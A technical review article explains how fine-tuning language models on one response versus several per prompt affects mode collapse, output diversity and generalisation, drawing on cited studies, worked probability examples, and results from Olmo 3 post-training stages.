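# Fine-tuning language models on one response or several per prompt: mode collapse and generalisation

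## What are single-response fine-tuning and mode collapse?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on examples of the text it should produce. Each example pairs a prompt (the model's input) with a response (the output it learns to predict). Developers use SFT to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, a summariser or a programming tool.

Most SFT datasets have one response per prompt. One is enough for a question about the boiling point of water at sea level, but other prompts have many good answers. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, give the example "write a function that sorts a list". A programmer could correctly call the language's built-in sort, or write merge sort or quicksort. If the training data contain only one of these solutions, the model may become less likely to produce the other two. Researchers call this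 kind of narrowing mode collapse, though the term has a more exact meaning, given below.

### Tokens, responses and the conditional distribution

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes the context (the prompt plus the response so far), computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. It then samples the next token at random according to those probabilities. Sampling temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax. Values below 1 concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly.

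Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before step $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The conditional distribution gives the probability of every possible response to one prompt. For the sorting prompt, it covers an enormous number of programs that differ in variable names, comments and layout, but most of the correct ones belong to a few families. A mode is one such family, meaning a distinct kind of valid response.

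### The two training losses

SFT lowers a quantity called cross-entropy. For each token in a training response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so an expected token costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. Over a whole response:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Single-response training averages this loss over $N$ prompts with one response each:

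$$\hat{L}_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Multi-response training keeps $K$ responses for each prompt, with $K$ at least two, and takes their mean first:

$$\hat{L}_{\text{multi}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_{ij})$$

Setting $K = 1$ turns the second formula into the first. Each prompt carries the same weight whatever the value of $K$.

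If the only training response to the sorting prompt is a merge sort, the loss on that prompt reaches its minimum, zero, when the model gives that exact program a probability of 1. A model that splits its probability evenly between this program and an equally good quicksort has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the training data also includes the quicksort, the even split minimises the loss, and a model that gives the quicksort zero probability has an infinite loss.

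A real training set has thousands of prompts, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The response to one sorting prompt may use merge sort and the response to another may use quicksort, and training on each affects the model's output for both prompts. If the responses are random draws from the distribution that the developer wants, both formulas estimate the right objective, the expected loss over all prompts and responses, but the single-response estimate is noisier.

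The number of epochs and the fine-tuning method both affect how much the noise matters. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so ten epochs of single-response training present each prompt with the same answer ten times. Amin and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, so it adjusts far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning.

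Zheng, Ma and Huang (2018), in *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation*, compared three ways to train a model on $K$ responses to the same input. "Sample One" picks one of the $K$ responses at random in each epoch. "Uniform" copies the input $K$ times, once for each response. "Shuffle" does the same and then reorders all the pairs before every epoch. In their translation experiments, Sample One gave much worse results once the pool grew beyond ten references, most of them machine-generated. They suspected that variation from epoch to epoch was the cause.

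### Mode collapse is relative to a target

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines mode collapse on a prompt as the case where a model's repeated samples resemble one another more than samples from a target distribution do. The opposite fault is over-dispersion, where the samples vary more than the target does. The definition uses a target because low variety is sometimes correct, as when a model gives the same boiling point a hundred times.

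To illustrate the comparison, suppose that programmers answer the sorting prompt with the built-in function 50% of the time, merge sort 30% and quicksort 20%, and that we treat each algorithm as a single outcome.

| Built-in / merge sort / quicksort | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of choices | Collision ratio | Expected loss against the target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (the target) | 1.49 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
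| 90 / 5 / 5 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.58 | 3.0 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 1.49 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

Entropy is the average surprise of a draw. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The effective number of choices is 1 divided by the chance that two independent draws match. The collision ratio is the model's chance of a match divided by the target's, so values above 1 indicate mode collapse and values below 1 indicate over-dispersion.

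The second row shows a collapsed model and the third an over-dispersed one. The model in the last row has exactly the right amount of variety but the wrong mixture, since it gives quicksort the share that belongs to the built-in function. This error shows up only in the loss, which is one reason to report reference loss, the average per-token cross-entropy on held-out reference responses, next to any measure of diversity.

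The variety of acceptable responses depends heavily on the task. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) measured how much texts differ in meaning in datasets with several human-written or otherwise accepted texts for each input. Their score is an entropy computed from the similarities between these texts, divided by the entropy of texts drawn at random from the same task. It was 0.15 for translation, 0.35 for paraphrase, 0.61 for peer review, 0.62 for image captions, 0.90 for stories and 0.92 for dialogue. The exact values depend on the datasets and on the model that computed the similarities, but the extremes are far enough apart that their order is hard to doubt. A model whose responses vary so little that they would count as collapsed in dialogue could therefore still vary too much for translation.

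Researchers also have to choose the target. Skobelev and colleagues use survey respondents' answers in one part of their work and programs that people submitted for coding problems in another. Amin and colleagues use the responses in each fine-tuning dataset. If a dataset is narrow, a model can match it closely and still give a narrower range of responses than people do.

### Why measures of variety disagree

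Real responses are not labelled by the algorithm they use, and two long programs almost never match character for character, so exact entropy and exact matching work best for short outputs such as survey answers and single tokens. Token-level variety also does not necessarily match response-level variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

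For longer text, researchers usually draw a batch of samples for each prompt and compare them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 and scored them in several ways:

- A lexical measure counts the distinct word sequences in the batch, adjusted for length.
- An embedding measure converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then takes the average distance between pairs of vectors.
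- The Vendi Score converts the same kind of similarity-based entropy that Chitale and colleagues used into an effective number of distinct outputs. It runs from 1, when all 16 are the same, to 16, when none resembles another.

Lexical diversity and embedding diversity can move in opposite directions. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with open weights and training data, with the version its developers trained to reason before answering. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The later model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories, so measuring lexical diversity alone would have been misleading.

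Amin and colleagues point out that a general-purpose text embedding may not detect when two programs look different but run the same algorithm, or look alike but behave differently. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its comments and variable names. This removes superficial differences, but two programs that use the same method can still have different trees.

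Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. It reflects variety only indirectly. Two models can both get half of their single attempts right but have very different pass@16 scores. If the first always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is 50%. If the second has an even chance on every attempt at every problem, its pass@16 is above 99.99%, because its extra attempts can succeed where earlier ones failed. But sixteen copies of one correct program earn the same score as sixteen different correct programs, so pass@k cannot show whether a model can solve a problem in more than one way.

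Wrong answers are often varied, so a base model's batch of responses may look diverse partly because it contains many different errors. Fine-tuning that removes these errors will reduce measured diversity, but this reduction is harmless. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute diversity twice, once over all samples and once over the correct ones.

Sampling temperature changes how varied a model's responses are without changing its weights, so figures from papers that use different temperatures are hard to compare. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, used 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 80 or 100 attempts.

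### Two meanings of generalisation

Claims that training on several responses per prompt improves "generalisation" can refer to two different tests. In one, the developer sets aside some prompts from the dataset before training and checks the model on them afterwards. Amin and colleagues test this way, for example by training on 800 prompts from an instruction-following dataset and testing on 100 others. Their mathematical guarantees also concern new draws from the same distribution as the training data.

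The other is out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on tasks or inputs of a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, such as code after fine-tuning on mathematics. Success on the first test is weak evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, because a model can learn the patterns in a dataset very well without learning anything that transfers.

Unseen prompts may still closely resemble the training prompts when both come from one dataset. Ni and colleagues found that many test questions in MathQA-Python, a set of mathematics problems with programs as solutions, used the same template as a training question, with only the numbers changed. They built a filtered version in which no template appears in both the training and test portions. Their 125-million-parameter model solved 77.6% of problems at the first attempt on the original version and 11.7% on the filtered one. The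 filtered version also has far less training data, so the shared templates may not explain the whole drop. Both figures measure performance on unseen problems, and neither comes from an out-of-distribution test.

### Where the worry came from

Researchers identified the problem with single references before the current generation of language models. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) called it "program aliasing" in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, a paper on systems that write programs from examples of inputs and outputs. In their example, two short programs direct a simulated robot. One repeats an action four times, and the other repeats it until the robot reaches a marker. Both fit the given example, but if the training data list the first as the reference, the usual loss treats the second as an error. To address this, they used reinforcement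 learning that rewards any program consistent with the examples.

Translation researchers had the same problem on a larger scale. *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2020) cites an estimate that an ordinary sentence has billions of valid translations, while the standard training data contain one. Collecting more from human translators is expensive, so its method samples paraphrases of the reference instead. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues tested the extra human references already in some datasets. Using four references instead of one raised their translation score from 34.5 to 35.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. For image captions, using five instead of one raised the BLEU score from 26.7 to 30.9. The larger gain for captions is in the expected direction, since captioning is the more varied task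 on Chitale and colleagues' scale, but two tasks with different models and data cannot establish a pattern.

Ni and colleagues brought the argument to pretrained language models and mathematics in 2022. They argued that a typical dataset supplies only one solution to a problem that has several. The loss pushes all probability towards that solution, and training repeats it over many epochs, so the model becomes overconfident. It then fails on new problems even with many attempts, giving a low pass@k. This explanation depends heavily on repetition, which is plausible in their case because they trained for about 145 epochs on their grade-school problems. Someone who fine-tunes for two or three epochs has less reason to expect the same damage. As a remedy, Ni and colleagues proposed letting the model sample more solutions during training, running them, and keeping those that reached the right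 answer.

Amin and colleagues named the problem the "mode lottery" in 2026. They emphasised sampling, whereas Ni and colleagues had emphasised repetition. One response is a single draw from a distribution with several modes, so the training data may contain one mode repeatedly while other valid modes hardly appear. Amin and colleagues also mention that the mode that appears is often the most rewarded or the easiest to generate. This bias is a separate problem from chance and needs a different fix. More random draws will correct an unlucky sample, but if a dataset's builders kept only the highest-scoring response, keeping the top four by the same score may just produce four versions of the same answer.

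## Does training on one response per prompt narrow what a model learns?

*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cross-entropy loss used in SFT narrows a model. At each position in a training response, the loss moves probability onto the one observed token and away from continuations to which the pretrained model gave about the same probability. Ni and colleagues made the same argument about whole solutions, and so does *TMS* (2026), which proposes a different way to do SFT.

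This correctly describes one training step, but a model trained on thousands of prompts need not end up narrower than its target, because steps on different prompts can cancel out.

### What one training step does to the alternatives

The scores that a model turns into probabilities are its logits. Let $z_a$ be the logit of token $a$ and $q_a$ the probability that softmax computes from it. If the observed token is $y$, the gradient of the loss on each logit is

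$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a} = q_a - \mathbf{1}[a = y]$$

The last term is a one-hot target, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the observed token's logit rises in proportion to $1 - q_y$ and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's current probability. The logit of a plausible alternative therefore falls further than that of an implausible one, which is what worries Wang and colleagues.

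Suppose every prompt in a dataset has two valid answers, A and B, each a single token, and the target distribution gives A 70% and B 30%. If a model already predicts 70/30, a training step on a prompt whose response is A raises A's logit by 0.3 (times the learning rate) and lowers B's by 0.3. When the response is B, the step raises B's logit by 0.7 and lowers A's by 0.7. Since A is the response for 70% of prompts, the average change to A's logit is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. If the model has drifted to 90/10, the average change is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, so training lowers A's probability back toward 70%.

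With $K$ responses to the same prompt, the average gradient is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial z_a} = q_a - f_a$$

where $f_a$ is the share of the $K$ responses that are $a$. If the responses are random draws, the expected value of $f_a$ is the target probability whatever the value of $K$, including 1. Extra responses make $f_a$ less noisy but leave its average alone.

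### Why unlimited prompts would prevent narrowing

Amin and colleagues prove the same result for complete responses. If a developer picks $K$ responses uniformly at random from a pool of candidates, the expected gradient equals the average gradient over the distribution that produced the candidates. For a given prompt, the covariance of the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. The guarantee covers only that distribution, so a source model with narrow output will produce narrow training data at any $K$.

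For one prompt, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y \mid x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the target distribution $p$, which no model can reduce. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that minimum. It is zero only when the model's distribution $q$ equals $p$. SFT would therefore recover the true conditional distribution if it had an unlimited supply of prompts with one random response each, a flexible enough model and an optimiser that finds the minimum. No prompt would repeat, so the model could not succeed by storing answers and would have to learn from what the prompts have in common.

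Amin and colleagues tested whether models pool evidence in this way on MOSAIC-1K, a benchmark they built with four paraphrases of each prompt and four valid responses. Training on one response per prompt gave a reference loss of 1.691, and training on four responses per prompt gave 1.622. Using four paraphrases of each prompt, each with a different response, did about as well at 1.616, so the responses need not belong to the same prompt wording. However, four paraphrases with near-duplicate responses reached 1.630, most of the same improvement. All three versions have four times as many training pairs as the baseline, which may explain more of the gain than the extra variety does.

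If single-response training leaves a model narrower than its target, one of the idealised conditions does not hold. The likely causes are too few data, memorisation over many epochs, and responses that are not random draws. A model may also become less varied than its base model simply because the fine-tuning data are less varied than the base model's output. This could explain the drop in variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured after SFT in one version of Olmo 3.

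### What memorisation does to the collision ratio

A model that does not pool information across prompts would store the responses it saw for each training prompt and sample from them in the same proportions. Trained on one response per prompt, it would always repeat that response, so any two samples for the same prompt would match. Two draws from the 70/30 target match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the collision ratio is 1/0.58, or 1.72.

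Skobelev and colleagues derive the general formula for a model of this kind. If $N_2$ is the target's effective number of choices (1/0.58 = 1.72 here), then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{N_2 - 1}{K}$$

| Model | Prompts whose training responses are all A | Expected collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises, K = 1 | 70% | 1.72 |
| Memorises, K = 4 | 24% | 1.18 |
| Memorises, K = 16 | 0.3% | 1.05 |
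| Pools evidence across prompts | any | 1.00 |

A dataset-wide check would miss this collapse, because the memorising model with $K = 1$ answers A on about 70% of prompts and B on about 30%, matching the target's overall proportions. Detecting the collapse requires sampling the same prompt repeatedly, which shows that the model always gives the same answer.

The formula is exact for a table of counts but not for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for every prompt. A real model will usually fall between full memorisation and full pooling. If its probabilities are halfway between the one stored response and the correct 70/30 split, the expected ratio at $K = 1$ is 1.18, the same as for full memorisation of four responses. Moderate memorisation therefore does much less damage than full memorisation.

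Small errors can still multiply over a long response, because two samples match in full only if they match at every step. Skobelev and colleagues give the example of a text with 50 decisions, each with 100 equally likely options and 1,000 observations. The memorising model's ratio is only 1.099 at each step but about 112 over the whole text. The calculation assumes that the estimates at each step are independent and that all branches behave alike, so it illustrates how errors compound but does not predict a real model's behaviour.

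Extra responses also help less directly in long texts than in the one-token example. Sixteen programs for the same task may share their opening tokens, but once they diverge, each context has only one observed continuation. From there, the model depends on what it has learned from similar contexts elsewhere.

### How many epochs does it take to memorise?

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on long worked solutions. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and used fewer unique examples when they repeated them more. Olmo 3 7B's top prediction matched 75.7% of the tokens in its training responses after one epoch, 78.8% after two, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32. Memorisation depended far more on the number of epochs than on the number of examples, and it was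 nearly complete after 16 epochs with either 200 or 3,200 examples.

On unseen prompts, repetition raised the loss on held-out responses and lowered the entropy of the model's token predictions, as expected from the memorisation argument. But average pass@k on the benchmarks rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32. This contradicts a simple version of Ni and colleagues' claim that repetition lowers pass@k.

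Part of the explanation is that the model learned to finish its responses. After one epoch, only 24% of them ended before the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response has no final answer to mark. The two Qwen models in the same experiments did get worse with more repetition. The 8-billion-parameter one peaked at 70.9% after 16 epochs and fell to 61.4% after 128. Pass@k can evidently rise while a model becomes narrower, if other improvements outweigh the lost variety.

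Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found a clearer drawback. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the model after 3 and 10 epochs. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was nearly the same (75.6% and 76.4%). But after 10 epochs the model gave much less probability to the reference solutions. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the reference loss, was 4.52 times as high.

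The later model also solved fewer problems when given three or more attempts at each, and its samples scored lower on lexical and semantic diversity. In a related test, where a separate model picked the best sample, raising the sampling temperature as high as 2.0 did not close the gap. Full fine-tuning reached this state sooner than LoRA, and its perplexity was already rising around the third epoch.

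Large developers often stop well before this point. Kopiczko and colleagues list two epochs for Olmo 3, on more than two million examples, and two to three for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Developers repeat smaller reasoning datasets more, with 15 epochs for LIMO, for example. The risk is therefore greatest when fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples for many epochs. Neither Kopiczko and colleagues nor Ruan and colleagues compared one response per prompt with several, so their results show the effects of repetition but not how much extra responses would have helped.

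*TMS* attributes the narrowing more directly to the single reference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SFT raised first-attempt accuracy but sharply lowered the entropy of the model's final answers. That is weak evidence of lost solution methods, because a competition problem normally has one correct answer and answer entropy tends to fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. Reinforcement learning preserved much more answer entropy and still solved many problems within 100 attempts, which suggests that SFT reduced variety more than necessary. But this comparison also concerns the variety of answers rather than of methods.

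### When the responses are not random draws

More prompts will not help if the selection of responses is biased. Suppose a developer samples four candidates for each prompt in the A/B example and keeps the one with the highest score, and A always scores higher than B. The developer keeps B only when all four candidates are B, so the training data contain B for 0.8% of prompts and A for 99.2%. A model that fits these data perfectly has a collision ratio of 1.70 against the original 70/30 target, almost as high as if it had memorised one random response per prompt.

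Amin and colleagues prove that this bias persists as the pool of candidates grows. If one mode dominates the highest scores, the expected gradient approaches the gradient for that mode alone. The bias comes from the selection step, which changes the target distribution. Cross-entropy still works as intended, since the model learns the distribution in its data.

### Variance, bias and the starting point

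Choosing training responses at random gives an unbiased estimate of the loss, but the fitted model's diversity can still be biased. The collision probability, which is the chance that two sampled responses are the same, is a sum of squared probabilities. If one training run gives a response too much probability and another gives it too little by the same amount, the average prediction is correct, but the average collision probability is too high.

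Skobelev and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. Imagine repeating the whole fine-tuning process many times, each time with new data and a new random seed. For a given context, let $q$ be the fitted distribution from one run, $p$ the target, $C(p)$ the chance that two target draws match, and $b$ the bias, meaning the average of $q$ over all runs minus $p$. The expected collision ratio is

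$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p^\top b\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the fitted probabilities across runs, summed over all tokens, and the second is the squared bias. Neither can be negative, so both push towards mode collapse. The third term, the alignment between target and bias, is positive when the model gives too much probability to options that are common in the target, and negative when it gives too much to rare ones. If the third term is negative enough to outweigh the other two, the model is over-dispersed.

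The A/B example shows each term at work. Each entry below is already divided by $C(p)$.

| Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises one random response per prompt | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Started at 50/50 and has not moved | 0 | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0.86 |
| Started at 90/10 and has not moved | 0 | 0.14 | +0.28 | 1.41 |
| Has learned 70/30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

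A small dataset can therefore leave a model too narrow or too varied, depending on where the model started and how far training has moved it. This is why Skobelev and colleagues say that SFT has no inherent bias towards mode collapse. But if the average prediction is already correct, only the variance term remains, and noise can only make the model narrower on average. If the noise is large, this result alone could support an early version of the mode-lottery argument.

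Changing the sampling temperature generally cannot undo such errors. Skobelev and colleagues prove that temperature preserves the order of the options from most to least likely. If a model has learned to prefer B on a prompt where the target prefers A, a higher temperature will bring it closer to an even split but will never make A the more likely answer.

### A limit on how wrong the diversity can be

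Their second result links diversity to the training loss. Let $C_k$ be the expected similarity of two samples for the same prompt, under any similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Then

$$|C_k(p) - C_k(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

with the KL divergence in natural-log units, or nats. The proof treats two samples as one pair. Because similarity lies between 0 and 1, its expected value cannot differ between two distributions of pairs by more than their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single samples, so the factors cancel.

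If a model's mixture is 90/10 and the target is 70/30, the KL divergence is 0.154 nats and its square root is 0.39. The gap in collision probability is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24, within the limit of 0.39. The gap must approach zero as the divergence does, but a model can match the target's collision probability and still have the wrong mixture.

The result is of little use for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A 400-token program with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 4 nats, which gives a limit of 2 on a gap that can never exceed 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not informative for their programming experiment. For text of that length, the theorem guarantees the right diversity only for an almost perfect model, and experiments are needed to find out how diverse less accurate models are.

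### Synthetic languages with a known target

Skobelev and colleagues needed a known target and many repeated runs to measure the three terms separately. They built two artificial languages in which the probability of the next token depends on the previous 16. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes, or 10,000 models in total.

The first language has 1,024 tokens. The models started from random weights and spread probability widely, with an average collision ratio of about 0.24 before training, which is extreme over-dispersion. They were still over-dispersed at the smallest dataset size, 32,000 sequences. At most larger sizes they showed mode collapse, because variance and squared bias outweighed an alignment term that stayed negative throughout.

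For the second language, which has 50,000 tokens, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. The ratio started at 5.2 and was still about 4.5 with 500 training sequences. At that point, variance accounted for more than the whole excess because alignment had already turned negative. Alignment was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it contributed at most 31% of the excess. The starting distribution therefore did not determine the sign of the alignment term after training.

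These results support the claim that the error can be positive or negative, and show that narrowing was more common once training was under way. The two setups differ in model size and language as well as starting point, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the starting point.

The first language is also the paper's closest match to single-response training. Its exact 16-token contexts almost never repeat, so nearly every context has only one observed next token. Diversity still moved towards the target as the data grew, which required the models to pool evidence across contexts. However, the small networks could represent this language exactly, and we can't assume that a pretrained model can do the same for human writing.

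### Survey answers

The second experiment used human answers from two United States opinion surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a survey question with lettered answer options. The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on real respondents' choices, using LoRA.

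For each combination of question and demographic group, they compared the chance that two independent answers from the model would match with the share of pairs of real respondents who gave the same answer. They computed the model's figure directly from its probabilities for the listed letters. They included only combinations with at least 60 respondents, which left 18,270 of them for the General Social Survey and about 8,000 for each of the others.

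Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 across the three surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to calibrated, at 0.99 to 1.10. A small amount of fine-tuning made its calibration worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22, but it recovered with more training. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models had medians within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

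Variance would explain the early rise, with the model overfitting to the few answers it has seen. But confirming this would require repeated runs at each dataset size, which the survey experiment did not include.

To check the mix of answers as well as their variety, Skobelev and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the respondents'. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and fell to between 0.06 and 0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data. The main comparison included people whose answers were in the training data. With only respondents held out from training, the final median ratios were 1.01 to 1.05, so the improvement did not depend on reusing those people.

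These datasets differ greatly from an ordinary SFT dataset because they hold many human answers per question. But a sample of 3,000 examples includes only about eight answers per question in the General Social Survey, drawn from as many as 2,512 demographic groups, so most exact prompts (a question paired with a group) probably appeared at most once. The models must have combined different groups' answers to the same question. This is good evidence that training on about one response per exact prompt can produce calibrated diversity when many prompts are closely related. It is weaker evidence about datasets in which every prompt poses a different problem.

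### Human programs

The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on accepted Python programs, sampled 32 programs per problem at a temperature of 1, and compared the structure of their syntax trees. To calculate the similarity of two programs, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other by the total number of nodes in both trees, then subtracted the result from 1.

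Some base models started above the human level and others below it. The table shows each model's results before and after training on the full dataset, for the problems where it produced at least two parseable programs both times.

| Model | Median ratio before | Median ratio after | Samples that parse, before | Samples that parse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
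| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

All four medians moved closer to 1, although Gemma 2 2B's was already very close. The Qwen figures are less reliable because the comparison excludes programs that do not parse, which made up 86.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's samples before fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-4B also reasoned before answering by default while the smaller Qwen did not, so the two ran under different conditions. The Gemma 3 result is the strongest evidence of SFT reducing mode collapse in code, since nearly all of that model's samples parsed both before and after fine-tuning.

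CodeNet has about 1.8 million accepted Python submissions for 3,113 problems, an average of 577 per problem before filtering. With that many responses per prompt, even a model that memorised them all would be nearly calibrated, with an expected ratio of 1.001 in the A/B example. The researchers also split the data by submission rather than by problem, so the models had usually trained on other solutions to the problems used for evaluation. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models learned how varied programs should be or learned the range of solutions to each problem.

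In both human-data experiments, Skobelev and colleagues varied the total number of training examples but not the number of responses per prompt. Their results refute the idea that cross-entropy always narrows a model, but they do not measure what a model loses when $K = 1$. Measuring that would require fine-tuning one model on one submission per problem and another on sixteen, then sampling repeatedly from each on problems that appear in neither training set.

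## How much diversity do fine-tuned models lose, and at which stage?

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers, and the models ended close to human variety. Developers of assistants often fine-tune on text that other models wrote, then train further on preferences and rewards. To measure the effect of this process, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the base model to the finished assistants. The largest loss of variety came during SFT on the output of two teacher models. A further round of SFT on data from more sources restored part of it, so SFT can either reduce or increase diversity.

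### Three ways to train one base model

The developers of Olmo 3 trained three lines of models from the same base:

- **Think** models reason before they answer. Their SFT data held about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for checkable answers.
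- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT and used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from several sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and RL followed.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied RL directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

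Karouzos and colleagues tested these models on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, with 16 responses to each. The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
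| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 in the Instruct line is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT began from a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second round of SFT therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%.

On story-writing, the effective number of distinct responses among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both finished assistants. An AI judge still preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the effective number fell from 2.1 to 1.3 in the finished Think model.

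Sampling temperature does not explain these losses. The researchers sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's diversity by 11% on average, which is small compared with a 62% loss and makes the measured gap smaller.

### What the two SFT datasets can and cannot explain

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to the breadth of their SFT data. The Think line's two teachers probably write in similar ways, so a model could match them well and still be far less diverse than the base model. To check this, researchers would need to sample the teachers repeatedly on the same prompts, but the study uses only the base model for comparison.

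In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), Llama 2 7B's language became less varied when the model was repeatedly fine-tuned on AI-written documents, but not when all the documents were human-written.

The Olmo 3 comparison is less controlled, because the two SFT datasets also differ in their prompts, whether they include reasoning, and their coverage of tasks such as function calling. The Instruct model had also been through both rounds of SFT. Some of the diversity it regained may have little value. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, embedding diversity rose from 0.083 after the Think SFT to 0.223 after the Instruct SFT, but an AI judge preferred the Instruct summaries to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for the Think summaries.

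The pattern has exceptions too. The Instruct SFT model was less diverse than the Think SFT model on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey formatting instructions. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think line's larger loss of diversity as uniform across all 15 tasks, but their own results for these two contradict this.

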